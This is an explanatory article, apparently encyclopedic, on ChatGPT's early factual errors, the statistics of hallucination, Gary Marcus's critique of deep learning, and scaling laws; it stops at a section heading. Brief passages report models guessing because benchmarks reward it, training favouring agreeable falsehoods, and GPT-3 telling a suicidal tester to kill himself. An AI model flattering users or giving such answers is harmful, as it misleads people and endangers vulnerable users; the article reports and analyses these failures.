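# ChatGPT's early unreliability and the dispute between Gary Marcus and the advocates of scaling

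## What was ChatGPT, and what was claimed for it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, opened to the public on 30 November 2022. A user typed a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and within seconds the program returned an essay, a recipe, some computer code or an explanation. Its answers were nearly always fluent but often false, and the false parts had the same tone as the true ones. Critics, above all the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, took these errors as evidence that people had overstated what AI could do, and argued that larger models of the same kind would keep making them. Advocates of scaling, which means building larger networks and training them on more text with more computing power, expected most of the errors to go away. Models released in the four years since then provide evidence about this dispute.

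### How a language model learns to write

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds it a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the network's probabilities closely match the patterns of written language. To produce text, the program picks a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), GPT-3, one of ChatGPT's predecessors, was trained on a large part of the web, all of Wikipedia and two big collections of books.

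A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so OpenAI added a second stage, described in its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022). People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI fitted a second model to those rankings and adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rankings record what people prefer, which is not always what is true, and OpenAI conceded that this stage had "no source of truth".

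### Why fluent text can be false

Researchers call a fluent statement by a model a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in the model's sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, explains how training produces such statements. A network learns spelling almost perfectly because its patterns recur constantly in the training text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the text mentions it once or never, the network has ample evidence that a date belongs at that point in the sentence but almost no evidence about which date. The same training therefore leads it to write grammatical sentences with invented birthdays.

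Their proof turns this into an inequality. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and set a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors. The task is only to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

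Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err-sort is the share of the test that it sorts wrongly. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies of text, and ordinary training keeps it small. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore write false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

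A program could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be useless. According to Kalai and colleagues, the second stage of training fails to teach a model when to give that answer because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests are therefore training them to guess when they are unsure. OpenAI had met a related problem in 2022, when training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

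*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations for hallucination besides the statistical one. Human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their judgments can favour agreeable falsehoods. Xu and colleagues also proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Their proof does not show how often a model will hallucinate on the questions people really ask, which is what the dispute over scale is about.

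### From GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

Most of the models named in this history belong to OpenAI's GPT family. OpenAI published GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. ChatGPT first ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The first reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, appeared in late 2024. These are language models given extra training so that they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

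Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and one day before Google's Gemini 4 Neon. NDTV's *ChatGPT के 4 साल पूरे* (2026), a fourth-anniversary review, describes ChatGPT's move from conversation to agents, programs that operate a computer and carry out whole projects. The name "ChatGPT" has therefore covered very different systems, and its errors in December 2022 came from GPT-3.5.

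### The first weeks

OpenAI had not expected much from ChatGPT. According to Kahn, early testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, admitted to doubts about whether a public release would work. More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its release. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which UBS called the fastest growth of any consumer application in history.

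How much of this was due to a better model is open to question. The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters* judged the text and code to be on a par with what GPT-3.5 had produced since early 2022, and attributed the excitement to the dialogue format, in which the system could handle even sloppy instructions. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, found ChatGPT much better than GPT-3 in the few cases it checked, such as whether lions lay eggs. OpenAI's own example was a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a sibling model, accepted the premise and described him as very excited to be there, whereas ChatGPT's answer noted that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose that example, but it does show progress on an older kind of error.

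ChatGPT still made many errors. Mike Pearl, a writer for the news site Mashable, asked it what colour to paint the Royal Marines' uniforms in a battle scene from the Napoleonic wars. It answered dark blue, but the marines wore red. In *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong*, Pearl admired how it revised its answers when criticised, but ruled it out as a source of information about the world. A post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it could not reliably count to four. Borji (2023) sorted its failures into eleven categories, including reasoning, mathematics, coding, bias and factual errors.

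The errors first did visible damage at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. On 5 December, five days after the launch, its moderators temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their reasons: the rate of correct answers was too low, the wrong ones "typically look like they might be good", and anyone could produce them with no effort or expertise. Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022) adds that there were thousands of these answers, and that many needed a close reading by someone who knew the subject. The site depends on volunteers and could tolerate some bad answers, but not ones that took seconds to produce and far longer to check. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that the ban was still in force when the site's parent network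 began to experiment with its own AI answers, which stay hidden until members have verified and edited them.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues later measured the problem in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023). They gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, each in a fresh session, and compared its replies with the answers that the original askers had accepted. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. They also had twelve programmers compare answers from both sources. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. Twelve people is a small group. The sample also deliberately gave popular and obscure questions equal weight, so the 52% is not the rate that an average visitor would have met. Still, the results support the moderators' complaint, because errors were common and competent readers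 often missed them.

### Three meanings of "overstated"

Praise came as quickly as the complaints. The Atlantic published Stephen Marche's "The College Essay Is Dead" on 6 December and Daniel Herman's "ChatGPT will end High School English" three days later. Ben Cost's article in the New York Post was headlined with the claim that ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may be stronger than the writers' own. Kahn was more careful and wrote that AI had reached what "might turn out to be its Netscape Navigator moment", a reference to the browser that brought most people to the internet.

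Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the most far-reaching forecast. On launch day, according to VentureBeat, he predicted helpful assistants soon, later something that "goes off and does tasks for you", and eventually something that discovers new knowledge. Ten days later he warned that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that its success at some tasks made it look better than it was. He wrote that people should not yet depend on it for important matters, and called it "a preview of progress".

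People who say that ChatGPT's admirers overstated it may mean that they misdescribed what the system could do in December 2022, or that they exaggerated its usefulness, for instance to students or to people who would otherwise have searched the web. They may also be objecting to forecasts of what would follow, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability. Altman's warning is consistent with his forecast, because he was modest about the present system and ambitious about future ones. A sceptic can fairly add that he risked little by being modest about the present when his company was raising money on its future. The Decoder suspected that the warning was partly clever expectation management, but also thought it was true.

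Evidence against one kind of claim about ChatGPT may not count against the others. ChatGPT's mistake in giving the marines blue coats shows that it was a poor reference work in 2022, but not that it was useless, since a cook who wants recipe ideas or a programmer who can run the code can easily catch mistakes. Google was still in business after the two years in Cost's headline, but that has no bearing on whether GPT-3.5 could write a passable college essay. Similarly, a hundred million users are evidence that people found some use for ChatGPT, but not that its answers were right. Even if a 2026 model gets the marines' coats right, the people who trusted ChatGPT on such questions in 2022 were still mistaken.

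Critics also conflated these claims. Vice reported that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers and, within a few lines, concluded that such systems "are not actually intelligent" and are good for amusement. That conclusion needs an argument beyond the observed errors. An error in 2022 counts against a forecast only if one assumes that its cause will persist in later models. Marcus had reasons for this assumption, which the advocates of scaling had reasons to reject.

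Even the first meaning, what the system could do at the time, is ambiguous, because it could refer to capability or reliability. A system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it is capable of, across repeated attempts, rewordings and changes of circumstance. A model that answers a hard question correctly in seven of ten tries is capable of answering it but not reliable. Much of the quarrel of December 2022 was between people who had seen the system succeed and people who had seen it fail. OpenAI had listed this inconsistency as a known fault in its announcement, noting that the model might claim not to know the answer to a question phrased one way but answer correctly when it was phrased another way. Altman told an audience in January that such systems were "impressive but not robust",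 and that they dazzled in a first demonstration but showed their weaknesses by the hundredth use.

Seven correct answers out of ten indicate capability only if guessing would do much worse. On yes-or-no questions, guessing gets seven or more right about one time in six, so the same score is weak evidence of capability. Repeated trials can also show that a capability is missing, at least under the conditions of the test. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and in ten independent trials the model answered 2 or 3 every time.

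The gap between capability and reliability widens quickly as a task gains steps. If each step succeeds seven times in ten, and failures at different steps are independent, a three-step task succeeds about 34% of the time and a ten-step task less than 3%. A program running unattended will nearly always fail at the ten-step task, though a user who can check each step and try again may complete it.

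## What did Gary Marcus argue?

Gary Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn language. His doctoral research was on mistakes such as "goed" for "went". Neural-network researchers of the 1980s had explained these mistakes without assuming that children follow grammatical rules, but Marcus's results suggested that they do. He became a professor of psychology at New York University. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and later started another, Robust AI. His frequent co-author Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at the same university who has written a book on how to give programs the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022) that "Ernie and I like to break things" and that much of what people credit to him is the work of both.

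### Doubts about deep learning

Marcus criticized deep learning ten years before ChatGPT existed. The technique, which trains neural networks with many layers, had just begun to win image recognition contests. In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a New Yorker article that the blogger pbokelly excerpted at the time, he called it "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He argued that it had no way to represent causes, such as how a disease produces its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. He also expected it to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling".

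*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) expanded this into ten concerns. Several depend on the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. A network learns from examples how to map inputs to outputs. It usually handles new cases that lie between its training examples, but nothing in its training guarantees a sensible output for cases outside them. Marcus argued that people get beyond their examples by using rules with variables. For example, a reader who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether she has one and whether her mother does.

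Marcus took much of his evidence from other researchers' experiments. One network had learned to tunnel through the wall of bricks in the video game Breakout, and a popular video credited it with realising that tunnels work. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a more efficient successor failed on slightly altered versions of the game, with the paddle at a different height or an extra wall across the screen. In another experiment, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

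In the 2018 paper, Marcus also conceded that in a world with infinite data and computing power, "there might be little need for any other technique". His complaint was partly about the quantity of data, because real data are finite and the world keeps producing situations that they do not cover. This left open how much of the world a very large training set would cover, and OpenAI's language models soon provided evidence on that.

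### GPT-2 and the missing world model

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on an old philosophical question, whether a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke hold that it can. Nativists, including Marcus, hold that it needs built-in structure, such as a capacity for grammar or for thinking about objects, space and time. GPT-2 had almost no such structure but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so it tested empiricism under favorable conditions.

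Marcus granted that GPT-2 had learned a good deal. It wrote fluently, kept to a topic and coped with typing errors. Given the words "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it supplied "Greek". But when he tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training text, it gave the right language only for the Spanish town of Figueres. It gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It also could not keep count. It gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each.

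Marcus argued that GPT-2 predicts words without keeping track of what they describe. It lacks a world model, which is an internal representation of things and how they behave that can be used to work out consequences. Someone who reads about the trophies imagines a table with two trophies on it, then changes the picture so that there are three. They can use the same picture to work out things the sentence doesn't mention, such as how many trophies will fall if the table tips over. A system that has learned only which words tend to follow "the total number is" can do no better than a plausible answer, just as it would if asked for a stranger's birthday. The mistake about the trophies is more telling than a wrong birthday would be, because the sentence contains everything needed to count them.

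Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told the New Yorker that if a machine could "perfectly predict the next word", that would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people understand plenty of sentences they did not expect, as Shakespeare's audience understood the comparison to a summer's day. This shows that one can understand without predicting, but it does not quite answer Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would amount to understanding. A perfect predictor would also have to complete the trophies prompt with "three". GPT-2's answer shows how far it was from perfect prediction, but not whether a larger model could get close.

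### How Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Marcus and Davis asked for access, and by Marcus's account the company promised it but never followed up. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay of the US Army Research Laboratory had access and ran their prompts for them that August. Summers-Stay and his colleagues Bonial and Voss later found, in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage* (2021), that the model's accuracy varied with the type of question.

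*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports the results of all 157 runs of about 80 prompts, in nine categories that included physical, biological, social and psychological reasoning. Most of the prompts were the beginning of a small story, which GPT-3 had to continue. Marcus and Davis tried nearly every prompt at two settings. At one, called temperature zero, GPT-3 always produced the continuation it calculated to be most probable. At the other, which Summers-Stay preferred, it chose with some randomness. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

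GPT-3 failed badly on some prompts. One prompt described a dining table too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Another described a defence lawyer whose suit trousers were stained but who owned a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. A third said the narrator had left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, and GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

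GPT-3 also succeeded on some of the tests. One long prompt gave a walker directions to an island and mentioned in passing that if she saw a Masonic lodge, she had gone too far. Several sentences later she looked up and saw the lodge, and GPT-3 correctly continued the story by saying she had overshot. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the MIT Technology Review article for which Marcus and Davis ran the tests, used six failures as examples and linked to the full list.

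Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard, so the tally is not an error rate. They also tried the prompts first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded any that the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. If the game had behaved exactly like GPT-3, only failures would have remained. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" themselves. Some of the grading is also debatable. One prompt described a diner trying to drink soup with his eyeglasses, and in GPT-3's continuation he asked a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this answer as a failure on the ground that nobody does that in a restaurant, although the situation in the prompt was already unrealistic.

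In the published list, GPT-3 succeeded in 48 of 82 runs at temperature zero, but in only 23 of 75 at the more random setting. In 27 cases a prompt succeeded only at temperature zero, and in five cases only at the more random one. Much of the nonsense therefore came from how the software chose among GPT-3's continuations. Other failures did not depend on the setting. Four prompts described an astronaut on the Moon looking towards the Earth during an eclipse, and all eight continuations were wrong.

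One group of prompts is almost a controlled experiment, because only one liquid changes between them. In each prompt, you have poured a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly added a teaspoon of that liquid. You are very thirsty, and you have a cold and cannot smell the drink.

| Added to the juice | Outcome at temperature zero | Outcome at the more random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You are in hospital | It tastes OK |
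| Suntan lotion | You are in hospital | It tastes kind of funny |
| Lubricant | You are in a hospital bed | The first sip is OK |
| Grape juice | You are dead | It tastes a little funny, and a look from your brother stops you |

Marcus and Davis counted the three hospital answers as successes and the death by grape juice as a failure. The successes deserve little credit, because at temperature zero the drinker is harmed whatever is in the glass. At the other temperature setting, the bleach tastes fine and the grape juice tastes funny. These results fit the explanation in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 described the drinker's death because similar phrases often follow such a set-up, not because it had inferred anything about mixing the two juices.

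### The argument step by step

Marcus never set out his case as a list, but its steps are these:

1. GPT-2 and GPT-3 make errors that no competent person would make. (Observation.)
2. The errors are systematic: the same kinds recur across subjects, wordings and generations of model. (Partly observation, partly a generalisation from hand-picked prompts.)
3. The errors recur because the models lack a world model. (Inference from the errors to their cause.)
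4. More data and more parameters will not supply a world model. (Inference from past models to future ones.)
5. An AI that people can trust needs a world model. (Assumption.)
6. So trustworthy AI needs another kind of system. (Conclusion.)

The errors are plain to see, and there is fair evidence that they are systematic. Marcus had reported that GPT-2 had the same trouble with the dry-cleaning question, and the eclipse answers were all wrong. Hand-picked prompts can show that a kind of error recurs, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

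The errors are weaker evidence that GPT-3 lacked a world model. Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reply that it had the relevant knowledge and needed a better prompt to bring it out, and they supplied an example themselves. When they gave GPT-3 a long introduction explaining that some actions have serious consequences and others are fine, then offered it a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", it correctly called a mixture of cranberry and grape juice safe. They answered that "you have no way of knowing in advance which formulations" will work. That shows that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not that it lacked the knowledge. The reworded prompt is also weak evidence for the defenders, because a random choice would have been right half the time.

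*GPT-3, Bloviator* claims that GPT-3 has "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. The results better fit a weaker claim, that GPT-3 had a poor and easily disrupted grasp of the world. In one arithmetic prompt, a court calls sixty potential jurors and releases 38. GPT-3 continued that this left a jury of twelve, with 42 potential jurors remaining. Marcus and Davis then found and removed an invisible extra space at the end of the prompt, and GPT-3 gave the correct number, 22. This suggests that GPT-3 could subtract, but not reliably, since a stray space was enough to change its answer.

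The claim that scale will not supply a world model is a forecast, and in 2020 it rested largely on a comparison of two models. *GPT-3, Bloviator* says that "a hundred times more input data" had helped only a bit. But by the figures in Marcus's own articles, the parameters had grown about a hundredfold, while the text had grown about elevenfold, from 40 to 450 gigabytes. A bigger problem is that the tests could not measure improvement, because Marcus and Davis had thrown out the prompts that a version of GPT-3 already handled well. A test built that way will turn up failures however much the model has improved.

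Marcus made a better argument for this step in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in 2020 that language models improve in a regular way as they grow, and had called these regularities scaling laws. Marcus objected that the laws describe how well a model predicts words in a sentence, while what "we desperately need to improve" is comprehension. He added that they are observed trends, not laws of nature, like Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He also cited work by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on models larger than GPT-3, in which the gains from scale began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

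This part of Marcus's case does not depend on hand-picked prompts, since the laboratories themselves made the measurements. But showing that predicting words differs from comprehension does not rule out that comprehension could still improve as prediction does. Marcus needed the DeepMind results to argue that it stays flat, and those results covered the model sizes that existed in 2021.

In June 2022 Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had probably gone up since GPT-2, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. On this view, a wrong answer is evidence that the world model is missing, while a right answer may be only "richer parroting of larger corpora". This reasoning protects his diagnosis from most evidence against it. He did offer a test he could fail, which was whether he and Davis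 could still find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to the next model. The test sets a demanding standard of reliability, and even a system with a rough world model could fall short of it.

### The hybrid remedy

The replacement Marcus proposed would combine deep learning with the manipulation of symbols. His Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) argues that AI needs both, and *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes a hybrid built around cognitive models. When he wrote the 2020 paper, subtitled "Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence", he was running a company called Robust AI, so he too had a commercial interest in the outcome.

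A symbol is a code that stands for something, and a program manipulates symbols by applying rules to them. Nautilus gives a school example: if x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x = 14. The rule works for any value of y, but a neural network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers unlike those in the examples. A system that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs is called neurosymbolic.

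The trophies show how such a system could work. A neural network reads the sentence and turns it into instructions to set the count to 2, add 1 and report the count. An ordinary program carries out the instructions and reports 3, and it would be just as accurate with 4,816 trophies. The network handles the countless ways people can say that they put something on a table, for which nobody could write all the rules, and leaves the arithmetic, which must be exact, to the program. The arrangement still depends on the network's reading. If the network takes "add another" to mean "replace one", the program will follow the wrong instruction and report 2. Most common sense, such as knowing what happens to a pen in hot coffee, is also harder to put into rules than counting.

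Marcus conceded that purely symbolic systems can be clunky and have done badly at recognising images and speech. He defended the value of symbols by pointing to a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players cannot memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. This shows that symbols still had uses, but it is not evidence for combining them with neural networks, because the winner contained no neural network. His other example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, did combine a neural network with a symbolic method, tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves. However, Go has exact rules that a programmer can write down in full, and everyday situations do not.

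### Unreliability as a danger

Marcus thought that people overrated AI, but he also thought it could do harm. In 2018 he worried mostly about the field itself. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reports his warning that overselling could lead to disappointment and another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest decline. By 2022 he was also writing about injuries and deaths. He wrote in Nautilus that a phone does no damage when it overlooks a photograph of a rabbit, but a single error by a radiology program or a driverless car can kill someone. He described a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the road, so the human driver had to take over. He also reported a test of GPT-3 as a possible counsellor for suicidal people, in which a tester asked whether he should kill himself and GPT-3 answered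 that he should.

After ChatGPT's release, this worry led Marcus to call for restrictions on AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 16 May he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, at the same hearing as Sam Altman, and called for a safety review before companies release such systems widely, like the one new medicines undergo.

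Marcus's call for a pause was consistent with his view that the systems were overrated, because the harm from a false answer depends on how many people believe it as well as on how often it occurs. He expected larger models to become more fluent without becoming more truthful, which would lead more people to believe their errors.

### Bender, Chomsky and LeCun

Other well-known critics shared much of Marcus's diagnosis but disagreed with him about the cause or the remedy. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote with Timnit Gebru and others that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat a great deal and understand little. Marcus quotes the phrase with approval, along with her complaint that overpromising about models like GPT-3 takes attention away from all other research. Bender goes further than Marcus in arguing that no system can learn meaning from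 the form of text alone. Marcus thinks it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had only text to learn from. In The Gradient he cites the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which readers understand without any pictures, though they have seen shoes and babies before. Bender and her co-authors also criticised the pause letter that Marcus signed, because they thought it focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected people already harmed by existing ones.

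Marcus takes part of his nativism from Noam Chomsky, the linguist who argued that children are born with a universal grammar. Both think that sentences have a tree-like structure, with clauses inside clauses, and that a system which treats a sentence as a string of words will miss it. But in a March 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected to language models chiefly as science, arguing that the models can learn languages no child could, so their success explains nothing about how children learn. Marcus wants to build machines that work, and he is willing to use neural networks to help build them.

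Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and one of the inventors of modern deep learning, initially opposed Marcus. When Marcus first posted GPT-2's counting errors in 2019, LeCun dismissed them as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. But after GPT-3 appeared, he publicly criticised it, citing the same exchange about suicide that Marcus used. LeCun agrees that a language model trained only to predict text lacks an adequate world model and that making it larger will not be enough. However, he expects neural networks to learn world models for themselves, for example from video, and sees no need for the hybrid of neural networks and symbols that Marcus recommends.

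## Why did others expect scale to remove the limits?

The belief in scale is older than GPT-3 and did not begin with language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power win in the end "by a large margin". He argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, simple programs that can use much more of it eventually overtake programs built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case the way to improve a program is to add human knowledge to it.

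Sutton used chess as one example. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton also drew a lesson that directly opposes Marcus's nativism. He argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in ways of thinking about space, objects or agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

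Sutton's history is not specifically about language models, though. The chess machine won by searching explicit moves, which Marcus counts as a symbolic method. Marcus could accept that computation beats handcrafted knowledge and still think that training a network to predict text is the wrong way to use that computation. The advocates of scaling needed evidence about that kind of network to answer him.

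### What the scaling laws measure

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided some. They trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measured each network's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With ample text and training, the loss depended on the number of parameters, $N$, in a simple way:

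$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8\times 10^{13}$$

The constant $N_c$ depends on how the software splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as models grow. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a fall of about 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.60 for GPT-3, with 175 billion, which is about 30% lower. The typical probability of the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) therefore doubles, from $e^{-2.30} \approx 0.10$ to $e^{-1.60} \approx 0.20$. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

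The figure for GPT-3 is an extrapolation to a network more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had trained, and it assumes that the network has enough text. The regularity of the trend impressed the advocates of scaling. The trend held over six orders of magnitude in size and showed no sign of bending. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, hardly affected the loss. As loss fell on the web pages used for training, it also fell on books and Wikipedia.

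Kaplan and colleagues were cautious about how far the scaling laws would hold. They had no solid theory of why the laws held, and they noticed that at some point the law for computation predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, so at least one had to fail by then. They put that point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and warned that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. By their formula for the computation used in training, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which was already within that range.

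Marcus's remark that these laws are observed trends, not laws of nature, is still fair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats them as local empirical models whose slope can change with the conditions. Theorists have made some progress in explaining them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data as $\gamma/(2\beta)$, where $\gamma$ describes how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token and $\beta$ describes how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. This doesn't address Marcus's complaint about comprehension, because it is a theory of prediction error.

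### DeepMind's correction

Kaplan and colleagues had advised anyone with ten times the computation to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They blamed the difference partly on the small size of many of the earlier networks and partly on the schedule by which training had reduced the size of its adjustments. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a further difference, that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. DeepMind's formula also has a floor:

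$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because people do not write predictably. The other terms are the penalties for a finite network and for finite training. The constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

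They tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training used the same amount of computation as that of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by hundreds of researchers, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

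Chinchilla's scores also bear on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, the three areas where Marcus had seen scale fall short. On a test of common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%, so the earlier weakness was partly due to a shortage of training text. On five tests of common sense, it gained between zero and about five points. Its reasoning was uneven. It did worse than Gopher on formal logic, college mathematics and mathematical induction, though it did better on most other tasks. Marcus was therefore too quick to see a limit in the truthfulness scores, but the reasoning results gave him some support.

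The correction also meant that GPT-3's failures, such as offering cranberry juice with bleach, might have come partly from too little training text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on twenty. DeepMind estimated that a network of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, and GPT-3 had been trained on 300 billion, less than a tenth of that. But the correction also made text scarcer relative to what larger models would need. DeepMind estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and Marcus had always allowed that networks might manage if the data were infinite.

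### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

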